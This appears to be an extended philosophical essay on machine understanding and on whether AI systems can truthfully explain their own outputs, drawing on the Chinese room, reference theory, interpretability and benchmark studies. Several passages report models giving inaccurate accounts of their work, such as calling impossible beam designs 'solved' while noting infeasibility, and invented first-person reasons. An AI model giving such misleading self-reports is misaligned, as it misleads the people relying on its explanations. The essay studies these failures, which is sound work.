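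Daniel Dennett went further and held that brains are syntactic engines too. A neuron reacts to the strength and timing of the signals it receives, not to what they mean, but evolution and learning have arranged neurons so that their reactions usually suit what the signals are about. Similarly, a pocket calculator's circuits respond only to voltages, but engineers have arranged them so that the display shows the right sum. On this view, an engine that works on form alone can track meaning if something has shaped it to do so, and anyone's understanding consists only of this.

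Searle would say that the calculator's display shows a sum only to people who read it as one. He distinguished the original meaning of thoughts from the derived meaning of words and machine states, which depends on someone's interpretation. Dennett denied that there is any original meaning, even in people. Fred Dretske took a position between them. He agreed with Searle that people use adding machines to add and that the machines don't literally add, but he held that a state can have content of its own if it has the right history of learning. That condition matters for language models because they get nearly all their abilities from training, while the man in Searle's Chinese room gets a finished rulebook.

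### Grounding and the octopus

Stevan Harnad accepted much of Searle's argument and turned it into a research problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. The problem is to explain how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads to more symbols that need definitions.

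Harnad's solution was to connect basic symbols to the world through the ability to recognise things with the senses, and to build other symbols from these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then pick one out on first sight. But Harnad did not think grounding was all there is to understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later argued that a robot with well-grounded symbols could still lack the feeling of understanding.

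Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their story, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages along an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good enough at statistics to learn to predict how each islander will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes one islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus responds convincingly with the kind of praise that followed earlier announcements. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

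Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, by which they meant the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate two islanders by intercepting their messages, but fails when one of them asks how to fend off a bear with sticks. The bear is a poor test now, because current language models, which have read vastly more than two islanders could write, give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender can consistently say that an octopus that had read more would imitate people better without being any closer to knowing what a bear is. But the defender then gives up the idea that a lack of meaning will show in the output, and the argument depends on much the same intuition as Searle's Chinese room, that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding.

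### Words that refer because of their history

Both stories assume that a speaker's words can be about things only if the speaker has some contact with those things or knowledge of them. Externalists in the philosophy of language reject this. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two appearances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a logic student called Luke texts it. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

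Luke has heard of Peano only in one mistaken sentence, and his only substantial belief about him is actually true of Gödel. When Luke says "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, in Hilary Putnam's example, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech".

If reference works like this, a model's words may refer to things even though it has no experience of them. It learns from text in which people used words to talk about things, so its inputs have a history that random shapes lack. Whether its words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community in a way that passes the reference on. Mandelkern and Linzen think its fairly normal conversation is evidence that it does, though they don't claim to have settled the matter.

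They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would accept that his words refer to things he has never encountered. This supports their point about reference, but Izzy has a human mind that can want to get out, so the example can't show that a model's words express wants.

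Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), also argue that AI systems can refer to things, but think the usual theories of reference are modelled too closely on humans. They propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training, even if it has no beliefs or intentions about that source.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that meaning requires intentions. They imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must have helped to fix what "bat" meant. They add that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, required people who pick up a name to intend to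 use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on Cappelen and Dever's account, a model could refer to the wrong person. If a famous boxer were the dominant source of the model's information about the name "Muhammad", the model would refer to the boxer when it told some other Muhammad his credit score. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models' outputs have only "ersatz" meaning. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the outputs, and often learn something true by doing so.

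Mandelkern and Linzen reply to this kind of objection that any intention a speaker needs in order to refer must be undemanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether models have even such modest intentions. They also think the surrounding words can determine which sense of an ambiguous word applies.

Other philosophers reject their account for different reasons. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not generally explain what it refers to. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models join human chains of communication but holds that their outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. If the outputs were meaningless and a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose, she could not say that it had told her something false, only that she had read a falsehood into it. That is a reason to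 prefer some account on which the words have content, though not any particular one.

### Whether reference is enough for "I wanted it to feel cold"

Suppose a painting program produces a grey-blue portrait and explains it with "I wanted it to feel cold". If externalists are right about the words "wanted" and "cold", the sentence means what it would mean if a human painter said it. It is then true only if whatever produced the sentence wanted the picture to feel cold.

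Luke's message referred to Peano but was wrong about him, so successful reference doesn't make a statement true. A speaker can likewise learn a word for a want from a community without having the want. If the ants had traced "I wanted it to feel cold" in the sand, the marks would have been neither true nor false, because they would have meant nothing. The externalist argument helps show that a machine's stated reasons do have meaning, so those reasons can also be false.

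The word "I" causes a further difficulty. Its history provides the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking, but the rule works only if there is a speaker. In Searle's room, the speaker might be the man, the whole system or the distinct person that Cole described, and these might want different things. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, but set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. This matters little for their main example, since "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false whoever says it, but the truth of "I wanted it to feel cold" depends on who "I" is.

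People can also produce meaningful words that don't express what they think. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses cases in which a doctor accidentally says something they didn't mean. A program's first-person reasons could always be like this, with a meaning that comes from English and no thought behind them. An engineer could still use such a program's explanation of why a bridge cracked, because she can check it against the bridge. A first-person reason is supposed to report the speaker's own state, so it loses much more of its value when there is no thought behind it.

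Cappelen and Dever defend a far more generous view in a later book, which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* quotes. Under their "Whole Hog Thesis", ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that can believe, desire and wonder. If that were true, a model could have wanted a picture to feel cold. But the thesis is about the model's states, and the history of the word "want" is not evidence for it.

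### What language models represent

Some evidence about those states comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations a trained network performs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as grasping connections and look for it at three levels. A model might connect different descriptions of one thing under a concept, connect concepts to represent facts about the world, or find a principle that connects many facts. Evidence at the first two levels bears most directly on whether any of a model's internal states are about the things it writes about.

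One of their examples is a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. This one responds to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in different languages, and to photographs of it, and its activity peaks only when the bridge is present in the input. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

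This experiment matters because a pattern could accompany every mention of the bridge without the model ever using it. Beckmann and Queloz draw on Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026), who hold that an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the system's behaviour concerning that thing and explains why the behaviour succeeds. They also cite Mollo and Millière (2025), who argue that training gives internal states a function by preserving them for what they contribute. A state with a function can malfunction, so it can represent the bridge correctly or incorrectly. This view is close to Dretske's condition that content needs the right history of learning.

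Othello-GPT provides evidence about changing facts. Researchers trained this small language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which a single move can flip many discs to the other colour. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet it produced legal moves even in games that began with an opening withheld from training. Those games make up a quarter of all possible games.

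Li and colleagues trained separate networks, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Their simplest probes failed. Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the probes were trained to identify pieces as "black" or "white". Simple probes could read the board almost perfectly when trained to identify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead. Both teams then altered the model's internal record of the board, and the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found very similar board representations in larger and more recent models.

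These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only tracks which words tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the results have limits. Othello is a tiny closed world with perfect information, and towards the end of a game the model seems to rely less on its record of the board and more on shortcuts. A model can therefore represent a situation and still produce its next output in some other way.

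A follower of Searle would answer that all of this could happen in the room. The man could do the network's arithmetic by hand, and his figures would contain a pattern for the bridge and another for a disc on the board, but he would recognise neither. Searle wrote that what matters about the brain is the actual properties of its activity, not the "formal shadow" of that activity, and an internal map of a game board might be another such shadow. Researchers also supplied the labels. They named a pattern "Golden Gate Bridge" after studying what activated it, and the pattern has no such label in the model.

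Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer two arguments that such a follower could use. The first is that a model encodes the letters of "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial encoding. Beckmann and Queloz explain that later layers add information from earlier words, so that "bank" after "mud" and "fish" comes to represent a riverbank.

Their other argument is better. They imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its texts were otherwise the same as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same settings as one trained on English, so the settings alone can't determine what the words are about.

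Externalists can accept this. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where people just like us use the word "water" for a different liquid that looks and behaves the same. Their word refers to that liquid and ours to H2O, even if nothing in anyone's beliefs distinguishes the two, so what is inside a speaker doesn't fix reference for people either. Inner structure and outside history may both help determine reference. A model that responds to photographs of a bridge as well as to text has a connection to the bridge that doesn't depend on words.

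The new evidence also weakens one of Searle's rejoinders. In 1980 he argued that the systems reply begged the question, because the only reason to credit the system with understanding was that it gave the right answers. Those who credit a language model with understanding can now also point to structures inside it that stand for particular things and guide what it writes. Whether such structures amount to meaning still depends on whether one accepts a theory like Dretske's or agrees with Searle that meaning requires something only certain physical causes can produce.

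Even on the more generous theory, representing coldness is different from wanting it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that beliefs and desires require dispositions to act as well as internal representations. To have something like the want it reported, the painting program would need a state that represented coldness and led it to make choices that conveyed it. If blue were unavailable, the same state should lead it to try bare branches or a pale sky. A representation of coldness would not be enough to show that the program had this want, since the altered Claude's representation of the bridge caused its answer, but what it said about itself was false.

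### Creative software and the room that explains itself

Mohammad Majid al-Rifaie and Mark Bishop brought Searle's argument into the debate about creative software. Searle distinguished weak AI, which uses computers to simulate thinking, from strong AI, which claims that the right program literally has a mind. Bishop reports in *Consciousness and Creativity* that he and al-Rifaie made the same distinction for creativity. Weak computational creativity simulates creative processes, and people remain responsible for whatever is creative in the result. A strongly creative system would be autonomous, conscious, and genuinely able to understand what it was doing.

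Bishop holds that no purely computational system can understand its own "creative response" to the world. He combines the Chinese room with an argument that if running the right program were enough for conscious experience, all matter would be conscious. He rejects that conclusion, and so denies that running a program is enough. This argument assumes that almost any object can count as running a given program. Searle later made a similar claim, that the molecules in a wall could be described as running a word processor. Chalmers and others replied that a computer, unlike a wall, would also have gone through the right states if its input had been different.

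Bishop concludes that any creativity in such a system is a projection of its engineer's intellect, aesthetic judgement and desire. This fits the news poet, whose "I like" came from its designers' templates, but it fits a language model less well. If a language model produces a grey-blue portrait and gives the explanation that it wanted the picture to feel cold, probably no engineer ever had that wish. If the model did not have it either, the explanation is false and does not describe anyone else's wish.

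In *On Acid Drops and Teardrops* (2014), Colton, Cook and colleagues asked whether people could perceive the computer in Searle's room as creative, which they considered more relevant to their field than whether it has a mind. They observed that the room gives out no information about what happens inside it. They suggested that people might be more inclined to perceive a mind there if the room explained its process, especially if that process involved making decisions or inventing new rules. They called this possible, though perhaps unlikely, and thought that explanations might make software seem more creative in the same way. They recommended that programs first title their works, then write commentaries on them, then tell stories about how they made them, and finally discuss them with people.

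This reply concerns perception, so it doesn't contradict Searle. Colton and colleagues treat creativity as a quality that depends on the perceiver, like colour in John Locke's philosophy. If they are right, a room might become creative because people came to see it as creative. Understanding doesn't work this way, since the man in the room doesn't learn Chinese when the audience changes its mind about him.

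Searle expected explanations to have the opposite effect. He agreed that people would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but he thought they would stop once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. Both predictions could be correct, because they involve different kinds of explanation. A list of rule numbers, like the one the man would give in English, would probably make an audience less willing to credit the program with a mind. A commentary full of decisions and moods might make them more willing, even if every word was invented. Colton and colleagues accepted that a program's stories about its work may include fiction.

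## Whether one can explain what one does not understand

A textbook contains an explanation of the tides in the sense that some of its sentences say why there are tides. Explanation in this sense is content, and whether it is right doesn't depend on who reads it out. A tutor who goes through the page with a student also gives an explanation, but hers is an act, which the textbook never performs. People expect the tutor, but not the textbook, to understand the tides. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out that one may properly say a theory explains a phenomenon, whereas understanding always involves a subject who understands.

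In *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, Turri proposes that an explanation should express understanding. His evidence comes from ordinary conversation. A person who is asked how a fire started can decline to explain by saying that she doesn't understand it herself, but replying that fires depress her would be irrelevant. It also sounds absurd to say, "I don't understand why it happened, but I can explain ..." Turri also derives this norm from three premises: people should assert only what they know, explaining consists of asserting answers to questions such as "why?" and "how?", and understanding is knowing those answers.

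However, a liar breaks the norm of assertion and still makes an assertion. Similarly, a witness who bluffs her way through an account of the fire may have explained it, even though she should not have. Turri leaves open whether the norm allows exceptions. Whether people call something an explanation also depends on its effect on the listener. In the experiments reported in *Explanation classification depends on understanding* (Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2018), people were more likely to do so if it caused the person who heard it to understand.

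### Understanding as a set of abilities

Suppose a father tells his small daughter that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. She believes him, and he is right, so she arguably knows why the house burned down. But most philosophers would say she doesn't understand why, because she has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

The philosopher Alison Hills describes what the girl lacks as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something happened can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also work out the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, including in similar new cases. Stephen Grimm describes a similar ability as answering "what if?" questions. The girl can repeat "faulty wiring", but she can't say whether the house would have burned if the power had been off.

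Some philosophers think that understanding why something is so is only a kind of knowledge. Morita discusses Sullivan's argument that knowing a proposition already requires the abilities on Hills's list. Morita replies that people may need some abilities before they can know anything, but that they gain new ones when they come to understand a fact, not when they just learn it. The daughter fits this description because she has learned about the wiring but can do nothing new with it.

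In a related account of science, Henk de Regt's *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* (2018) holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they base their explanation on an intelligible theory, meaning one they have the skills to use fruitfully. By his test for intelligibility, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists should be able to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as molecules striking the walls of a container can see that heating it will raise the pressure, because faster molecules strike harder and more often. A student who can only put numbers into the gas law will get the right pressure without seeing why it had to rise.

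Both accounts define understanding by what someone can do, so researchers can test machines against them. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies de Regt's criteria to artificial scientists. Searle's Chinese room would pass such tests if its rulebook were good enough, so his followers will treat a pass as at most evidence of understanding.

### Four speakers who may not understand

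Suppose a geology teacher records a talk on why earthquakes cluster along certain lines, and her school plays it after she retires. Like the museum's audio guide, the recording is true and meaningful but has no understanding of its content. The pupils still learn from it why earthquakes cluster. This is consistent with Turri's norm, because the teacher did the explaining and the loudspeaker only delivered it.

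Suppose someone asks a pupil why there are infinitely many prime numbers, and he recites Euclid's proof from memory. This case is harder, because he is a speaker and he is answering the question. In the proof, one multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that the list omits. For instance, the list 2, 3 and 5 gives 31, which is a prime not on the list.

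The pupil's recitation is true and meaningful, and he may know what every word means, but he doesn't understand the proof. If asked whether it would still work with 1 subtracted instead of added, he has no idea. Someone who understands the proof can see that it would, as long as the list contains more than the number 2, because the result still isn't divisible by any prime on the list. Yet a classmate who follows the pupil's recitation learns why there are infinitely many primes, and may end up understanding the proof better than he does.

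Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher looks similar, but this teacher lacks belief in what she teaches. She rejects the theory of evolution on religious grounds. She recognises that the scientific evidence supports it, though, and thinks it her duty to teach accordingly, so she studies the theory and teaches it well. Lackey used the case to argue that pupils can gain knowledge from a teacher who lacks it. What the teacher says is true and has meaning, and her pupils learn why species change.

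Her grasp of the theory can be as good as any biologist's, even though she doesn't believe it. She can put it in her own words, correct a pupil who thinks that giraffes grew long necks by stretching, and predict what will happen to bacteria if a patient stops taking an antibiotic too early. Philosophers who count understanding as a kind of knowledge will say that she understands the theory but not why species change, since she doesn't accept that they do. De Regt's account doesn't need this qualification, because using a theory skilfully doesn't require believing it. Physicists, for example, understand Newton's theory of gravity very well even though they know it is not strictly true.

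The case therefore can't show that someone can explain without understanding. But if the teacher can explain evolution without believing in it, a language model's apparent lack of beliefs would not by itself stop it from explaining evolution.

The fourth speaker is a gallery guide. A visitor asks why a dark painting has a patch of yellow in the corner, and the guide reads from the artist's notes, "I put the yellow there because the rest looked too sad." The sentence is meaningful, and if the artist was honest, it is true and the visitor learns why the yellow is there. The guide understands the words but may not understand the choice. He couldn't say whether orange would have worked as well, or what the artist would have changed on a smaller canvas.

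The explanations these speakers pass on without understanding came from people who did understand them: the retired geologist, Euclid, the biologists and the artist. Critics of Lackey's example raised a similar objection about knowledge, that someone earlier in the chain still knew the theory to be true. But new proofs found by computer suggest that an explanation need not begin with someone who understands it. Even if the program understands nothing and no person had thought of the proof before, a mathematician who works through it learns why the theorem is true.

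### Explaining the world and explaining oneself

The mathematician needs only her own understanding because she can check every step. Many explanations of the world are harder to check. A patient told why her knee hurts has little to test the explanation against. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* notes that listeners in this position have to judge how trustworthy the source is as well as how convincing the explanation seems. Still, the patient could get a scan or ask another doctor, and neither check requires knowing anything about the first doctor's mind.

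The artist's note about the yellow is different because it describes her own reason. A visitor can cover the patch with a thumb and agree that the painting looks too sad without it, but that confirms only that sadness would have been a good reason to add yellow. She may have added it to cover a stain and thought of the sadness later. There may be other evidence, such as an early sketch with "too gloomy" written in the margin. Researchers can sometimes test a program's account of itself against its internal workings. But most listeners have only the speaker's word, which is weak evidence unless the speaker was in a position to know.

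Understanding a subject isn't enough to know why someone did a particular thing. An art critic may understand far better than the artist why yellow lifts a dark picture, and still not know why this artist used it. Explaining one's own action may take very little understanding of the subject. A man who says he ducked because he heard a bang doesn't have to know how sound travels. He needs to have heard the bang, to have ducked because of it, and to be able to tell that this was why.

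A language model that can restate an account of the tides, apply it to an unfamiliar coast and correct a mistaken version is therefore in much the same position as a good tutor. This skill is not evidence that the model can explain why it chose the word "grey" in a poem. When it gives a reason, its use of "I" can also mislead. The gallery guide can say "I" without misleading anyone because visitors know the guide is reading someone else's notes. The news poet's "I like" resembles notes read without saying whose they are, except that the people who wrote the template had never seen the poem.

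### Potemkin understanding

People seldom have time to test someone on many cases before relying on them. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that the concept of understanding helps to solve this problem. People need to find robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably across varied situations, and understanding is a sign of it that they can look for more quickly. A patient can't watch a surgeon perform a hundred operations but can ask her to explain one. Queloz and Beckmann admit that the sign is imperfect, since some people who understand a subject very well lecture on it badly. With language models, the main worry is that they may explain a subject well without being competent in it.

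In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether models can explain concepts they do not understand. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is correct everywhere. On this view, exams work because people misunderstand things in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for a definition exposes the mistake. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation is wrong elsewhere. The name refers to the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

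Their main experiment used a definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then looked at how often a model failed to use a concept that it had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
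|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 (1 = guessing) | about 28% |
| Produce an example under set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit a text so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

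A model might have a mistaken but consistent idea of a concept, so Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, had to identify which it was. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

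A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, as the pupil who recites Euclid's proof does. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that a student who states the quadratic formula may have to use it a few times before anyone credits him with understanding it. They tried adding correct classifications to the keystone, and found that models which passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further examples. This partly answers the objection, since a few correct uses would normally be good evidence that a student understood the concept.

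The post's other main complaint is that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. The post also accuses them of inflating the failure rates by doubling them, and halves all the figures to undo this. But they doubled only the rate for classification, where guessing would be right half the time, so the 40% failure rates for producing and editing examples are not inflated.

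Some of the failures may also have had little to do with the concepts. To judge whether models could recognise a bias, the study used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and took the majority view of three psychologists as the correct answer. A model that disagreed may have understood the bias but read the post differently. In the literary tasks, a model might have to illustrate a paradox while writing about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". A person who understood paradoxes could still fail the other requirements. The contradictions between a model's own answers are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on anyone else's judgement of what counts as a paradox.

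### Correct actions with wrong explanations, and the reverse

Mancoridis and colleagues asked for definitions, whereas Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested explanations of why something works. Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly read measurements from a computer system, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting the system's performance, chose a change and saw the result. Chacón Sartori scored the action as a success if performance improved, and the explanation as a success if the measurement Claude had named changed as Claude had predicted. GPT-5.2 served as a check.

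In one task the model tried to speed up ten small programs by giving hints to the compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. It could see only a few indirect measurements of the processor's activity. Its actions succeeded 72% of the time, but its explanations only 41%. With one program, it proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly moved from 22.2%, so something else must have caused the improvement.

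The other task was to adjust the training settings of a small image-recognition network, and the model could see direct measurements of how training was going. The pattern was reversed, with the model's explanations succeeding 90% of the time and its actions 60%. Once, it correctly diagnosed that a change of training method had made learning unstable and applied a standard remedy, but the network's error on new images then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

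Chacón Sartori concludes that successful action and a correct explanation are not enough for understanding, even together. The action must also be based on the explanation, just as a belief counts as knowledge only if someone holds it because of her evidence. This applies Davidson's "because" to know-how. An engineer who has the right theory of a fault but fixes it with a lucky kick has not shown that she understands the machine.

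The results are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. A measurement can change as predicted for some unrelated reason, and a correct explanation can concern something that nobody measured. Chacón Sartori acknowledges this and puts the uncertainty of the scores at 10 to 15 percentage points. The two tasks also differ in more than what the model could see. The model had 24 possible changes to choose from in the training task and 12 in the compiler task, and decades of published advice about compilers may have helped it choose good changes without a good theory of why they work. The best speed-up in the cache example was only 1.3%, so success there is hard to distinguish from noise. An appendix also reports average success rates for actions of no more than 33% when the length of the model's history varied, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% in the main result.

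The failed remedies don't clearly count against understanding either. Doctors understand many diseases they can't cure. Chacón Sartori answers that a doctor usually knows when she can't help and says so, while the model prescribed with the same confidence throughout. That criticism is fair. The model lacked a sense of its limits in those cases, but it may still have understood its diagnoses well.

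*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (September 2026) found a similar split when AI systems investigated simulated universes with altered versions of familiar laws. When the law of drag was altered, all five runs made accurate predictions but only one found the correct exponent. When the law of gravity was altered, four of five runs found the exponent but only one predicted well over a long period. These results show that a system can have one ability without the other, but only 22 of the 60 planned trials had produced results, too few to establish how often this happens.

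### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Potemkin benchmark on models from 2026, and the models it tested are now about two years old. The closest work tests whether newer models can use rules they have stated correctly. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models inferred the rules of invented physical worlds and then had to apply them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials. In the other two, it stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it when rewriting the rules in a usable form. GPT-5.5 never failed at that stage, but it made later mistakes and passed only two trials.

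*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives a more striking example. It tested Claude Opus 5 on beam calculations, including some designs that could not have carried their loads and should have been rejected. In one set of 20 impossible designs, with all the assumptions spelled out, the model accepted 15. Of those 15 answers, 13 included a statement that the design was infeasible but still reported the problem as "solved". The model did much better on a set of newly written designs, rejecting between 14 and 18 of 20 depending on what else the question asked for. It could evidently recognise an impossible beam, but the 13 answers show that its verdict did not reliably reflect that recognition.

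Some gaps of this kind have causes other than a failure of understanding. In *ISA-Bench* (2026), 14 models wrote low-level programs for unusual machines, and on average their plans scored better than the code meant to carry them out. But one model failed to draw a rectangle because it used its entire output allowance on reasoning and never submitted any code. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested whether models could work out how circuits behave in the game Minecraft and then build some. The best model succeeded only 26% of the time. Hints about what to investigate roughly doubled every model's success rate, so much of the difficulty was in finding the rules.

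The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the Potemkin results alongside contrary evidence and describes models' understanding in use as real but uneven. Hills's account allows for this, since someone can have some of the abilities she lists without the others, or have them only for some cases. A model may therefore be able to explain rhyme and tides as a tutor does, but be closer to the reciting pupil on sunk costs. A listener can find out which it resembles on a given topic by asking it to handle a new case.

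A model's explanations can also understate what it knows. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with their answers to direct questions about grammar. In the languages with the most training text, Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, before any training to follow instructions, was 47 percentage points more accurate by the first measure. The gap was 7 points for the largest. Part of the difference probably comes from small models' trouble with the question format, but judging them by their answers alone would greatly underestimate the grammar they use.

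## Explaining an output only by the steps that produced it

If a machine's stated reasons are hard to trust, people could ignore them and explain its outputs only by the steps that produced them, as Graff recommends for opaque models. A program small enough to describe completely shows how much this approach would leave out.

### Four explanations of one word

Suppose a program writes a line of verse about the day's news, and today's item is "Flood destroys homes, one missing, rescue under way". A dictionary scores five of these words for how pleasant they are: −3 for "flood", −3 for "destroys", 1 for "homes", −2 for "missing" and 1 for "rescue". The program averages the scores and gets −1.2. If the average is below −1, as it is here, the program sets a variable called "mood" to "low" instead of "ordinary".

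The program then fills the gap in "All night the ___ river rose". Each candidate word has a stored score for how well it fits each mood and another for how well it sounds in the line. The program multiplies the fit score by 0.6 and the sound score by 0.4, adds the results and prints the word with the highest total.

| Word | Fit, low mood | Fit, ordinary mood | Sound | Total, low mood | Total, ordinary mood |
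|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| bleak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| bright | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Suppose a reader asks why the program printed "grey". One answer is a full trace of the steps. The scores averaged −1.2, which is below −1, so the program set the mood to low. It then scored "grey" at 0.70, "bleak" at 0.58 and "bright" at 0.44, and printed the word with the highest score. This explanation is true if each step happened and followed from the one before by the program's rules.

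A contrastive explanation is that the program printed "grey" rather than "bright" because the news was gloomy enough to lower the mood. This is true only if the mood made the difference between the two words, and it did, since "bright" would have won by 0.74 to 0.34 on an ordinary day. The mood doesn't explain why the program printed "grey" rather than "bleak", because both words fit a low mood equally well. "Grey" won because it sounded better. The trace is the same in both cases, but the correct explanation depends on which alternative the reader has in mind.

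"The program picks dark words on bad days because its designer thinks poems should suit their day" is true if the designer thinks so and wrote the rule for picking words for that reason. This is a reason explanation, but the reason belongs to the designer rather than the program.

Finally, the program might print "I chose 'grey' because the flood made me sad". This is true only if "I" refers to something that was sad about the flood and whose sadness led to the word. Calling the program's low mood sadness would not make the sentence true. If tomorrow's headline were "No flood, no homes destroyed, nobody missing", anyone saddened by the first report would be relieved. But the program has no scores for "no" and "nobody", so it would average −3, −3, 1 and −2, get −1.75 and print "grey" again. The first-person sentence therefore adds a false claim about how the program responds to floods. Someone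 who had only the trace would be better informed about the program, though they would not know what the designer was trying to achieve.

### The 2012 commentaries, phrase by phrase

The news poet of 2012 is a real program of this kind. Colton and colleagues published three of its commentaries and described the program in enough detail that readers can match the phrases to events.

| Phrase in a commentary | What the program did | What the phrase adds |
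|---|---|---|
| "generally a bad news day" | Found that the past day's articles had a lower sentiment score than average | The news was bad, and not just below average |
| "I read an article" | Retrieved one of the five gloomiest articles and extracted key phrases | The program followed what the article was about |
| "Apparently" | Copied out sentences from the article | Some caution about whether they are true |
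| "I wanted to write something highly relevant" | Ranked its poems by their relevance to the article | A wish |
| "a serious story, but I have concentrated on flourishes" | Ranked its poems by how rare their words were | A decision made in spite of the seriousness |
| "I wrote this poem" | Printed the top-ranked of 1,000 candidates | An author at work on one poem |

The phrase "a bad news day" fits 17 January 2012 fairly well. The program set its mood to bad that day and chose an article about the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. But its rule compares each day with an average, so during a long run of happy news the program would still label the less happy days bad.

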